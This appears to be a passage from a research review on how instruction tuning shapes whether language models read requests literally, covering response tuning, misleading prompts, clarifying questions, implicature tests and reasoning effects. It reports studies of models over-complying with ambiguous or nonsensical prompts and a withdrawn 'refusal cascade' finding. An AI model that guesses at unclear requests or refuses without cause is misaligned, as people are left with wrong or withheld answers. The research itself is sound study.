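| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4% | not reported |

The chess models were the exception and replied to almost every prompt with a chess game. When asked how US states got their names, one began with a pawn move. The maths models were less affected, but they tended to end ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in their training data did.

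A win rate of 24% is still poor, as the model loses about three comparisons in four. Hewitt and colleagues printed three answers from the rule-based model and thought only one was really good. These models have a basic tendency to respond to the request, but they are much less skilled than a good assistant.

### What the pairing adds

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried response tuning on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Human raters found most of the answers acceptable. The acceptance rate, averaged over three datasets, rose with model size, from 84% for the response-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 90% for the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

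The models followed requests less closely when they had not seen requests during tuning. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them when tuned on full demonstrations and 69% when tuned on responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. In one example, a teacher wanted exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model tuned on responses alone put the keywords before the question and separated them with commas. The model tuned on full demonstrations got both details right.

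The loss was in precision about stated details, so pairing requests with answers seems to have taught these models to follow the wording more closely. This doesn't necessarily mean they learned to put the wording above the purpose, since a teacher who asks for semicolons presumably wants them. But it suggests that the part of tuning that depends on seeing requests is, to a fair extent, training in following them exactly.

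An and colleagues also mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 answers, again without any requests. The refusals included an explanation of which safety rule applied. The tuned models then refused many unsafe requests, nearly as often as models also trained on the unsafe requests, and didn't refuse harmless ones noticeably more often. To do this, a model has to recognise which requests the refusals fit. The tuning data didn't pair refusals with requests, so some of that ability must come from pretraining.

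### How much information tuning has to supply

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure. They define the complexity of a task T, at a score of δ and with access to a model's weights θ, as

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

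The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones, and their figures are upper limits on the shortest length.

The experiments used SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, open models from 2025. The results mostly favour the hypothesis. The pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on grade-school maths with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following with verifiable constraints such as word limits, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score, five times as much as for its best maths score. After the full course of later training, programs longer than about 10,000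 bits made little difference on either test.

That is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. However, the developers of both models had included training data for IFEval and the maths test in the later stages, which could account for part of the drop. Those stages also include more than supervised tuning, so the effect can't be attributed to supervised tuning alone.

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). Its experiments gave a pretrained model only a restricted, "superficial" part of what its aligned version had learned. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still fell short of the aligned version on maths and on questions that tempt people into false answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the restriction, which allows changes only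 to the model's output layer, is an arbitrary definition of "superficial". On their measure, changing that layer alone requires a long program and still gives low scores. Another objection is that tuning changes more than format. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that instruction tuning changes how a model's attention heads pick up relationships relevant to an instruction.

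The number of bits that tuning adds may not matter much to whether a model follows a request's wording or its purpose. The sentence "Take every request literally" has 28 characters, which is 224 bits before compression. If a model obeys it, its answer to every unclear request changes. Tuning can therefore be superficial, in the sense of adding little information, and still decide how a model interprets people.

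### Misleading prompts for models and people

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, studied altered instructions using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 prompts for it. Some described the task correctly, some described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, and some included an irrelevant remark. They trained models with each prompt on 4 to 256 examples.

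Models learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. Misleading prompts had mixed effects, and each model did worse with at least one kind. The choice of answer words had a much larger effect. For one small model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points.

Webson and Pavlick also tested T0++ without giving it any examples. This model has 11 billion parameters and had been tuned on many tasks with written instructions. Its accuracy was 78% both when the question was whether the first sentence justified the second and when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. When the prompt contained a remark about how annoying inflections are and how good it is that Middle English lost most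 of them, T0++ scored 72%. Webson and Pavlick doubted that a person could do that, and concluded that models don't use instructions the way people do.

Two years later, a team including both of them gave the same kinds of prompt to people (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*). They recruited crowd workers and counted each person's answer to only one test question, so that nobody could learn the task along the way. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentences for which the instruction and the original task had opposite correct answers.

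People were good at ignoring irrelevant remarks. With the remark about Middle English, they gave the right answer to the original task 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Without a usable instruction, both people and models defaulted to judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. This part of the 2021 argument therefore fails, because the behavior cited as a sign of not understanding is a sensible human habit.

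When a prompt clearly asked for a different task, people did it, but T0++ and Flan-T5 (another model tuned on language tasks) often did the original task instead. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently. For example, when asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while GPT-4 always answered the original one. OpenAI has said little about how it trained GPT-4, so it is unclear which stage of training explains its better results.

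A model that treats a question about grammar as a question about logic has ignored the wording, so these failures should not be counted as literal compliance. If anything, they look like overreach, though there is no sign that the model was guessing at anyone's purpose. It had probably just learned that two sentences and a yes-or-no question usually call for one kind of judgment.

A person can also depart from an instruction's literal meaning, but for better reasons. In a small pilot study, Webson and colleagues had students answer 32 items in a row. One student, who was asked to judge grammar and got no feedback, thought nearly every sentence seemed fine. The student decided that grammar might also cover whether a statement was true to the text, and answered on that basis. Other students followed their instructions strictly. People disagree about when to stop reading an instruction literally,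 so "what a human would do" is an awkward standard for a model.

### Does surface training lead to surface compliance?

Kung and Peng conclude from these results that some tuned models learn the form of answers and make little use of what the request means. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues and An and colleagues think that the ability to understand requests comes from pretraining and that tuning only activates it.

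Under both conclusions, tuning mostly teaches form, but they differ on what the finished model can do. The second has better support, at least for models of 7 billion parameters and up. In the ranking test, models that had not been tuned could already match requests with answers, and the refusal experiment is hard to explain without this ability. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, a possibility they did not study. Their main model was also about a tenth of the size of Hewitt and colleagues'.

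If the second conclusion is right, training a model on the surface features of answers does not necessarily make it take requests literally. Suppose a programmer asks, "Can you suggest changes to this function?" and the pretrained model assigns an edited function three times the probability of a list of suggestions. If tuning promotes both kinds of answer equally, the ratio stays at 3 to 1, and the tuned model edits the code 75% of the time. The tuned model keeps the interpretation of the request it learned in pretraining, whether or not that interpretation is literal.

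The form of the answers can still accidentally change which reading of a request the model follows. If the tuning data contains many lists and little edited code, the adjustment might promote lists six times as strongly as edits. The ratio of edits to lists becomes 3 to 6, and the model edits the code only a third of the time. It looks too literal to the programmer, but it learned that answers tend to be lists, not that it should take requests literally.

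The experiments so far can't show how often this happens, because none of them scored models on requests where the wording and the purpose call for different answers. Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test could be adapted to measure it. The adapted test would compare a literal answer with one that serves the purpose, before and after tuning, instead of comparing the right answer with the answer to an unrelated request. A shift in the ranking would mean that tuning had changed how the model interprets requests as well as the form of its answers.

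This experiment would be harder to interpret on current models. Hewitt and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers increasingly include instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and they used OLMo partly because its makers had not deliberately done so. With a newer model, an ability that seems to come from pretraining on ordinary text may really come from these demonstrations.

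## Ambiguous requests: guessing, covering every reading or asking

Researchers who altered or removed instructions mostly did not study requests with several sensible readings. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, illustrate ambiguity with the question "Who played Annie?" Film versions of the musical from 1982, 1999 and 2014 each have a different lead.

A demonstration writer who gets this question can pick a film and name its star, name all three actresses, or ask which film the person means. Any one of the names satisfies the wording, so a writer who cares only about the wording can stop at one. A writer who also cares about the person's purpose has to choose among the three options without knowing what that purpose is.

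### Which response serves whom

Suppose 60% of the people who ask who played Annie mean the 2014 film, 30% the 1982 film and 10% the 1999 film. A writer who answers "Quvenzhané Wallis" gives the 60% the right answer. The rest get a wrong one, and if it doesn't mention the year, some of them won't notice. Naming all three actresses makes the answer slightly longer, but it gives everyone the name they wanted and helps anyone who didn't know there was more than one film. Asking which film they mean also gets everyone the right name, but they have to send a second message, when a guess would have given most of them the answer immediately. For this question, covering every reading is probably best.

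That changes when a full answer is long or there are many readings. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, give the example "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" An answer that covers weddings, interviews and funerals makes the person search for the part that applies to them, which one short question would avoid. They count up to three questions as clarifying and more than three as interrogating, which they think no sensible user would put up with.

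Sometimes the missing information is a value judgment. If a parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for their child, a model that silently picks a standard substitutes its own judgment for the parent's. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this as a lost chance to deliberate, but accepts that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

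The choice between guessing and asking can be put in numbers. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, score a model +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtract a cost λ for each question. If the best guess is right with probability p, and one question would settle the matter, then

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

score from asking = 1 − λ

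Asking is better whenever p is below 1 − λ/2. With λ, the penalty for asking, set at 0.1, a model should ask unless it is at least 95% sure of its guess. For the Annie question, guessing scores 0.2 and asking scores 0.9, so guessing would win only if the penalty were above 0.8. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much a question annoys people, which a demonstration writer has to estimate without meeting them.

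### How often models answer anyway

Unclear requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, and it marked more than 23% as missing something critical to a good answer. OpenAssistant had told its volunteers not to submit unclear requests, so ordinary users may well send more of them.

Su and Cardie tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. This suggests that the models notice ambiguity and answer anyway. However, they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so a tendency to say yes may explain some of the result. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee,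 Kum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for prompts that assign a model two opposing roles. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of answers to ordinary tasks.

*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) covers a wider range of inadequate requests. It defines over-compliance as giving a substantive answer when the request calls for clarification, refusal or deferral. Gupta wrote or collected 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, and ran them on four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, under two system prompts. A rule-based program sorted the 3,200 responses into nine categories. The models over-complied between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time, and only GPT-4.1-mini over-complied less often when the system prompt encouraged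 clarification.

Gupta also reported at first that only Claude Haiku 4.5 went through a "refusal cascade" on ambiguous prompts. A revised analysis withdrew this claim because the cascade disappeared when each prompt had its own session. It had come from running prompts one after another in a shared conversation. The revision, which added repeated runs and more human checking, still found widespread over-compliance. But the range of 58.0% to 98.8% comes from the original analysis, so its exact endpoints are less reliable than the general finding.

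These rates don't show how often models guess. Su and Cardie counted any response that neither asked a question nor refused as a plain answer, so naming all three actresses would qualify. That response would presumably also be substantive enough to count as over-compliance under Gupta's broad definition, though Gupta reports a strict one too. Tests of finished models also can't show which stage of training produced the behavior. Newer models may do better on some of these prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time.

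### Why a question looks like a bad answer

Developers often collect training data one turn at a time. A writer who responds to the Annie question with "Which film do you mean?" never sees the reply, so the demonstration contains no answer and looks unfinished next to one that names an actress.

People who compare answers face the same problem. Suppose three raters compare "Quvenzhané Wallis" with "Which film do you mean?", and two have the 2014 film in mind while the third has the 1982 film. The first two prefer the name because it is correct and the question tells them nothing, so the name wins by at least two votes to one. If the raters could reply to the question and see the next answer, all three would get the name they wanted, whereas the guess would still satisfy only two.

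Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants guess. Herlihy and colleagues made the same conjecture and added that annotators' preferences may differ from users'. For example, some raters prefer longer and more detailed answers than users do.

Both teams were mainly thinking of preference training, but the argument applies to demonstrations too. A model that imitates its writers perfectly produces clarifying questions as often as they did, so it will produce few if the format discourages writers from asking them.

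### Which stage of training is responsible

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two stages. They studied three ways people make sure they understand each other: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what was said. They had models write the expert's next message at each point in conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity donations. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of these acts. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

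To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues tuned the open model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT, and saved ten versions along the way. They measured how closely each version's use of the three acts in the emotional-support conversations matched the human supporters', after correcting for chance agreement. More supervised tuning made no clear difference. They then trained the best version on preference data from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and again saved ten versions. Agreement fell as this training went on, with an average correlation of −0.79.

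The training data may explain why models seldom ask questions. The assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the UltraChat conversations. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the preference training discouraged them. UltraChat's conversations run over several turns, so single-turn collection can't fully explain why it has so few questions. Perhaps ChatGPT, which wrote the conversations, already seldom asked.

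The result is less clear for clarifying questions alone than for the three acts together. The model asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of messages after supervised tuning and 0.9% after preference training, but its agreement with humans about when to ask fell. With so few questions to compare, the estimates for the finished models are very uncertain. The null result for supervised tuning shows only that more training on conversations with few questions doesn't teach a model when to ask, as one would expect of imitation. Demonstrations with well-placed questions might have a different effect.

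### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues changed how the preference labels were made and kept the candidate questions the same. They used factual questions for which several annotators had recorded different answers, and simulated a user for each answer who wanted that answer. Supervised tuning on about 8,000 examples with clarifying questions written by GPT-4 taught three small models to ask such questions. Each model then produced six candidate questions per request. A simulator replied to each candidate on behalf of every user, a model answered the request using the reply, and the candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The team calls preferences based on these scores double-turn preferences. No human annotators rated the conversations.

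They compared the result with preference training based on an existing reward model, which had learned from ratings of single turns. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of wanted answers that a system gave with the share of its answers that somebody wanted:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
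| Supervised, always asks first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, plus single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks first, plus double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead produced better questions with every model. Some of the advantage of asking may be artificial, though, because scores also rose on questions with only one answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the wanted answer, and its replies could help narrow it down even though Zhang and colleagues threw out any that stated it.

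The researchers also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering, with ties going to the direct answer. After supervised tuning, the Llama 2 version asked 12% of the time. Training on double-turn preferences raised this to 56% and its F1 from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate, so a human annotator would have thought many of the extra clarifying questions unnecessary. The model was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right.

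### The price of asking

Telling a model to ask has a similar drawback. When Shaikh and colleagues added such instructions to GPT-3.5's prompt, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. Its few clarifying questions still came in the wrong places.

More recent methods penalize or limit questions. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains coding models with a budget that counts each question separately, so a model can't get around the budget by putting several questions in one message.

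In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from long image descriptions and used reinforcement learning to reward the model Qwen3-8B for recovering them from a simulated user. When allowed one question per missing detail, the model recovered 78% of the details after training, up from 28% before. Without questions, it did no better than before training, so it had learned to ask rather than guess.

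In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to reproduce a picture with help from either the original or the trained model. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer to the picture. But the questions were more demanding. Each was about 21 words longer, each answer was about 17 words longer, and the whole exchange grew from 195 words to 267. Both models kept asking until the person decided to stop, so the study doesn't show whether the trained model would stop at the right time by itself. With simulated users, it tended to stop too early.

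Developers can avoid the extra turn by training a model to cover the readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to list several interpretations in one response, with an answer to each. This approach suits the Annie question better than the outfit question.

Supervised tuning can also teach a model when to ask, if the demonstrations show it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy showed this with a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. The researchers then tuned it on demonstrations from an oracle, a program that was given the right item and asked only what was needed to single it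 out. The tuned model asked in every ambiguous case and in no others, and scored 0.938 on average, against 0.584 for a model that never asked. Two standard reinforcement learning methods failed to improve on the tuned model, and the researchers' own method reached 0.940.

Deciding whether to ask was unusually easy in this task because the prompt listed the possible items, and a list of one meant no question was necessary. Human writers also have no oracle to tell them what the customer wants. Still, the result makes it hard to blame supervised tuning itself for guessing.

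Imitation can't teach a model how large the penalty for asking a question is. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, the supervised loss treats a needless question and a wrong answer alike, as departures from the demonstration. If customers became so impatient that the penalty for a question rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a guess with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.2 and asking would score only 0.1, but the tuned model would go on asking until someone tuned it on new demonstrations.

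## Tests of implied meaning across kinds of instruction tuning

"Who played Annie?" is hard to answer because it doesn't specify which film the person means. Other remarks have a meaning that nearly everyone understands, even though the words don't state it. Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Taken literally, Juan hasn't said whether he can come. Esther understands that he means no because she assumes his reply is relevant to her question and knows that work would keep him away.

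Juan implies that he isn't coming without saying so, which the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature. Juan could cancel it by adding "but I'll come along afterwards" without contradicting himself. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) defines an implicature as making a belief (here, that Juan isn't coming) more probable than its opposite, and a cancelling remark as making that belief less probable again.

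A model that interprets only the literal words can't tell that Juan's reply means no. It would have the same trouble with requests, because people often imply what they want. For example, "Can you suggest changes to this function?" can mean "please change it". Implicature tests therefore check for an ability that a model often needs to serve someone's purpose, but they don't cover practical goals that the person neither states nor implies.

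### A yes-or-no test

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) took 600 such exchanges from an existing collection and wrote two versions of each. One version of Juan's exchange ends with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model gets the item right if it gives the correct version a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers couldn't get these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those models write "yes" or "no" instead. They used six prompt wordings, with and without solved examples.

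The study compared four groups of models: pretrained models, a model tuned on dialogue, models tuned on task collections, and models tuned on varied individual demonstrations. Task collections use one written instruction for a whole dataset, while each individual demonstration has its own instruction.

| Training | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | OPT-13B | 61.0% | 67.4% |
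| | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Task collections | T0 11B | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Varied demonstrations | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 79.6% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| | ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% |
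| | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People (average) | | 86.2% | |

With five examples, every model tuned on varied demonstrations beat every other model. Without examples, Cohere-command did no better than Flan-T5. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, because a single example raised Cohere-command's score to 72.8%, and examples with random answers worked as well as examples with correct ones.

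Most of the tuned models did better than the pretrained ones, and those tuned on the most varied demonstrations did best. They should have done worse if imitating example answers simply taught models to stop at the literal meaning. Variety may help because a model can learn a dataset's pattern of answers without using the instruction if the instruction never changes. T0 and Flan-T5 behaved this way in Webson and colleagues' experiments, often doing a familiar task instead of the one the prompt described. Ruis and colleagues also suspect that variety matters, but they did not test this separately.

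### What else differed between the groups

The groups differed in more than their demonstrations. T0 and Flan-T5 have 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. Size clearly matters, since the smallest text-001 model scored only 56.5% without examples, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The growth rate that Ruis and colleagues report suggests that the 6-billion-parameter Cohere-command would score about 68% with five examples, still above Flan-T5.

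OpenAI also kept its training methods secret, so some of the advantage may come from preference training. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison. The closest they had was a pair of Cohere models, which they say differ only in instruction tuning. Tuning raised the score by 10 points with five examples, but by less than 2 points with none.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, avoided the secrecy problem by testing open models with a released version from each training stage. The models had to explain what a speaker meant by a reply, such as answering "Are you going to the gym?" with "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", and why someone might choose that reply over another. GPT-4.1 then judged which of two models had explained the reply better.

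The supervised version beat the pretrained one in five of six comparisons, winning 61% to 74% of the time. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose pretrained version won 57% of the time. Preference training improved on supervised tuning in all six. Tuned models write clearer explanations, which may have helped them with the judge, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with human ratings. Pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already averaged around 6 out of 10, which fits the claim that tuning mostly brings out what models learned in pretraining.

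Developers can also train models directly to infer implied meaning. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes supervised and preference training on examples that spell out the reasoning from what someone says to what they mean.

### Ability and habit

All six prompt wordings require the model to fill in what the reply means, and three include an explicit request for its implied meaning or intent. A model can pass such a test and still answer literally when nobody tells it to look for an implication. When Ruis and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 "Have you seen my phone?", it replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone." A helpful person would say where it was. The same model got almost 80% of the test items right when given five examples.

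VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, looked at how a model interprets messages by default. In their game, three directors each see one side of a block structure and tell a builder, GPT-4.1-mini, what to place. The builder received no advice on interpretation, an instruction to take messages at face value, or questions to help it think about what the directors meant.

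When copies of the same model acted as directors and the builder could try out moves first, the share of correctly placed blocks rose by 5.8 percentage points with no advice, 6.4 with the face-value instruction and 8.7 with the questions. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini is by default closer to a literal listener. The evidence is weak because the improvement from the questions was borderline significant (p about 0.05, in 40 games) and was one of eight such comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, neither kind of advice made a reliable difference. The questions may also have helped simply by making the builder more careful.

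### Thinking and the literal "some"

Reasoning in writing before answering helped some of the models that Ruis and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 86.5%, about the human average, but lowered text-davinci-001's from 74.5% to 67.3%. Many newer models reason this way by default, and users can often adjust how much they reason or turn it off.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used these settings to change how long a model thinks without changing its weights. They focused on "some", which usually implies "not all", and "or", which usually implies "not both". In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model answers yes or no to whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". Yes is the implied reading and no is the literal one.

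The tests covered 40 open models and seven commercial ones. In 30 of the open models, thinking made the reading of "some", "or" or both significantly more literal. On 300 items with "some", the open model Qwen3-8B chose the implied reading 38.8% of the time without thinking and 1.1% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the drop was 55.6 percentage points. GPT-5's rate of choosing the implied reading of "some" was 20.6 percentage points lower at high effort than at minimal effort.

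Both DeepSeek-V4 models were exceptions and read "some" less literally with thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also did so when the answer was yes or no, but not when they had three options. Much of Sonnet's change was a general increase in "yes" answers.

The effect of thinking on Qwen3-8B also depended on the question's wording. When Kou and colleagues rephrased the question so that "no" was the implied reading, thinking made that reading 22.7 points more common. In a version with three options, thinking again made the model more literal, but that version asked whether one sentence follows from the other, which invites a logical answer. The evidence for a literal shift is stronger for Qwen3.5-9B, which became more literal with both the original and the rephrased question.

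To see when a model's interpretation changed, Kou and colleagues cut off its reasoning at different points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all", the implied reading of "some", 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full reasoning. In 67% of its reasoning texts about "some", the model gave the implied reading when cut off early but the literal one at the end. Kou and colleagues suggest that the model first considers the implied reading, then checks what strictly follows from the words and drops it.

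Steering the reasoning gives this account some support. When Kou and colleagues started Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the share of implied readings of "some" rose from 1.3% to 44.9%. A neutral sentence of the same length raised it only to 11.5%. Other results fit less well. Qwen3-32B showed only the later fall, with no early rise. In the Qwen3-8B texts where the reading changed, words such as "technically" came before the change only about a fifth of the time, and they were just as common in texts where the reading didn't change. Cutting off the reasoning to force an answer is also an intervention, so the forced answers don't directly show what the model would otherwise have been computing.

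Thinking did not make the models literal about everything. With thinking, Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 on figurative language. Its score on items from Ruis and colleagues' test rose from 68.8% to 75.3%, a change within the margin of error. A model can fall back on the strict logical meaning of "some", but the strict meaning of "I have to work" doesn't answer Esther's question.

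Kou and colleagues also reran the benchmark from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*. With thinking, Qwen3-8B recognised 65.2% of the implicatures of words like "some", compared with 100% without it. Its score for recognising that a speaker had cancelled such an implicature rose from 46.4% to 94.2%. The higher score may not reflect better understanding, because a model that never draws the inference will be right whenever the speaker cancels it.

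These experiments did not include orders, but the same habit could matter there too. Someone who asks an agent to delete some of the log files presumably wants to keep the rest, though deleting all of them would satisfy the strict meaning of "some".

### The stage at which the reading changes

Kou and colleagues also compared versions of open models from successive training stages, with thinking off and the same four solved examples in every prompt:

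| Model and stage | "Some" read as "not all" | Indirect answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, pretrained | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| + supervised tuning on reasoning | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B, pretrained | 43.6% | 69.8% |
| + supervised tuning | 42.3% | 73.3% |
| + preference training | 37.2% | 70.5% |
| + verifiable rewards | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Tülu-3 8B, supervised | 46.2% | 76.5% |
| + preference training | 14.1% | 73.7% |
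| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Version tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 85.9% | 73.7% |

Supervised tuning made OLMo-3 much more literal about "some" and hardly changed OLMo-2. The Qwen model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was far less literal than the pretrained one, although Kou and colleagues warn that such pairs may differ in more than the training stage. All three tuned models were better at understanding indirect answers, in line with Ruis and colleagues' result. Supervised tuning seems able to make a model more literal about one kind of expression while improving its understanding of another, and whether it makes a model more or less literal depends on the training recipe.

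These comparisons can show at which training stage a change occurred, but not which demonstrations caused it. The figures for "some" are also imprecise because the core sets had only 26 to 33 items per word.

Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would produce the literal reading. In Tülu-3, the shift to the literal reading came earlier, with preference training. When developers applied this kind of reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained OLMo-3, with rewards for following instructions, the rate of implied readings rose from 75.6% to 89.7%.

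### Whether the literal answer is a mistake

"Some boys play" is true even if all of them do, so a model that doesn't conclude "not all" has made no logical error. But the question was what the speaker believes, and a speaker who knew that all the boys play would normally say so.

Kou and colleagues planned to compare the models' answers with human answers but did not. They cite earlier experiments in which 54% to 100% of adults, depending on the task, rejected sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B gave the literal answer to such sentences 96.7% of the time. In some of the human experiments, people rejected these sentences less often under time pressure, though other researchers dispute that finding. Extra time therefore seems to favour the implied reading in people, the reverse of what happened in most of the models.

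People don't always agree about indirect answers either. In Ruis and colleagues' study, five people judged each of 600 items, and all five chose the official answer for 409 of them. For 30 items, at most one person did, and the official answer to 18 of those was wrong. One of the 18 listed "I'm drowning in work" as a no to "Are you busy?" In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci question assuming a single correct interpretation when human judgments vary so much.

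Some remarks have two opposite readings. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which one person has a lot of backstory to explain and the other says, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and a model had to give both readings for full credit. Even the strongest models tested struggled with ambiguity.

A fairer test of "some" is whether a model takes account of what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only part of the set. A panel of annotators reviewed 24 scenarios and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and acceptable whenever the speaker had not. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's rate of implied readings differed by only 4.2 points between the two situations. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open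 model, differed by 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort. Qwen3-32B's result can't be defended on the grounds that "some" is logically compatible with "all", because the scenarios included what the speaker knew and the model made almost no use of it.

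## False premises and self-defeating requests

Questions also sometimes rest on false assumptions. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model did not point out that there is no reason to eat a sock. It replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, with some experts believing that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state and others linking it to refuelling after a demanding activity. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of this, and left the matter to the meditator's personal experience.

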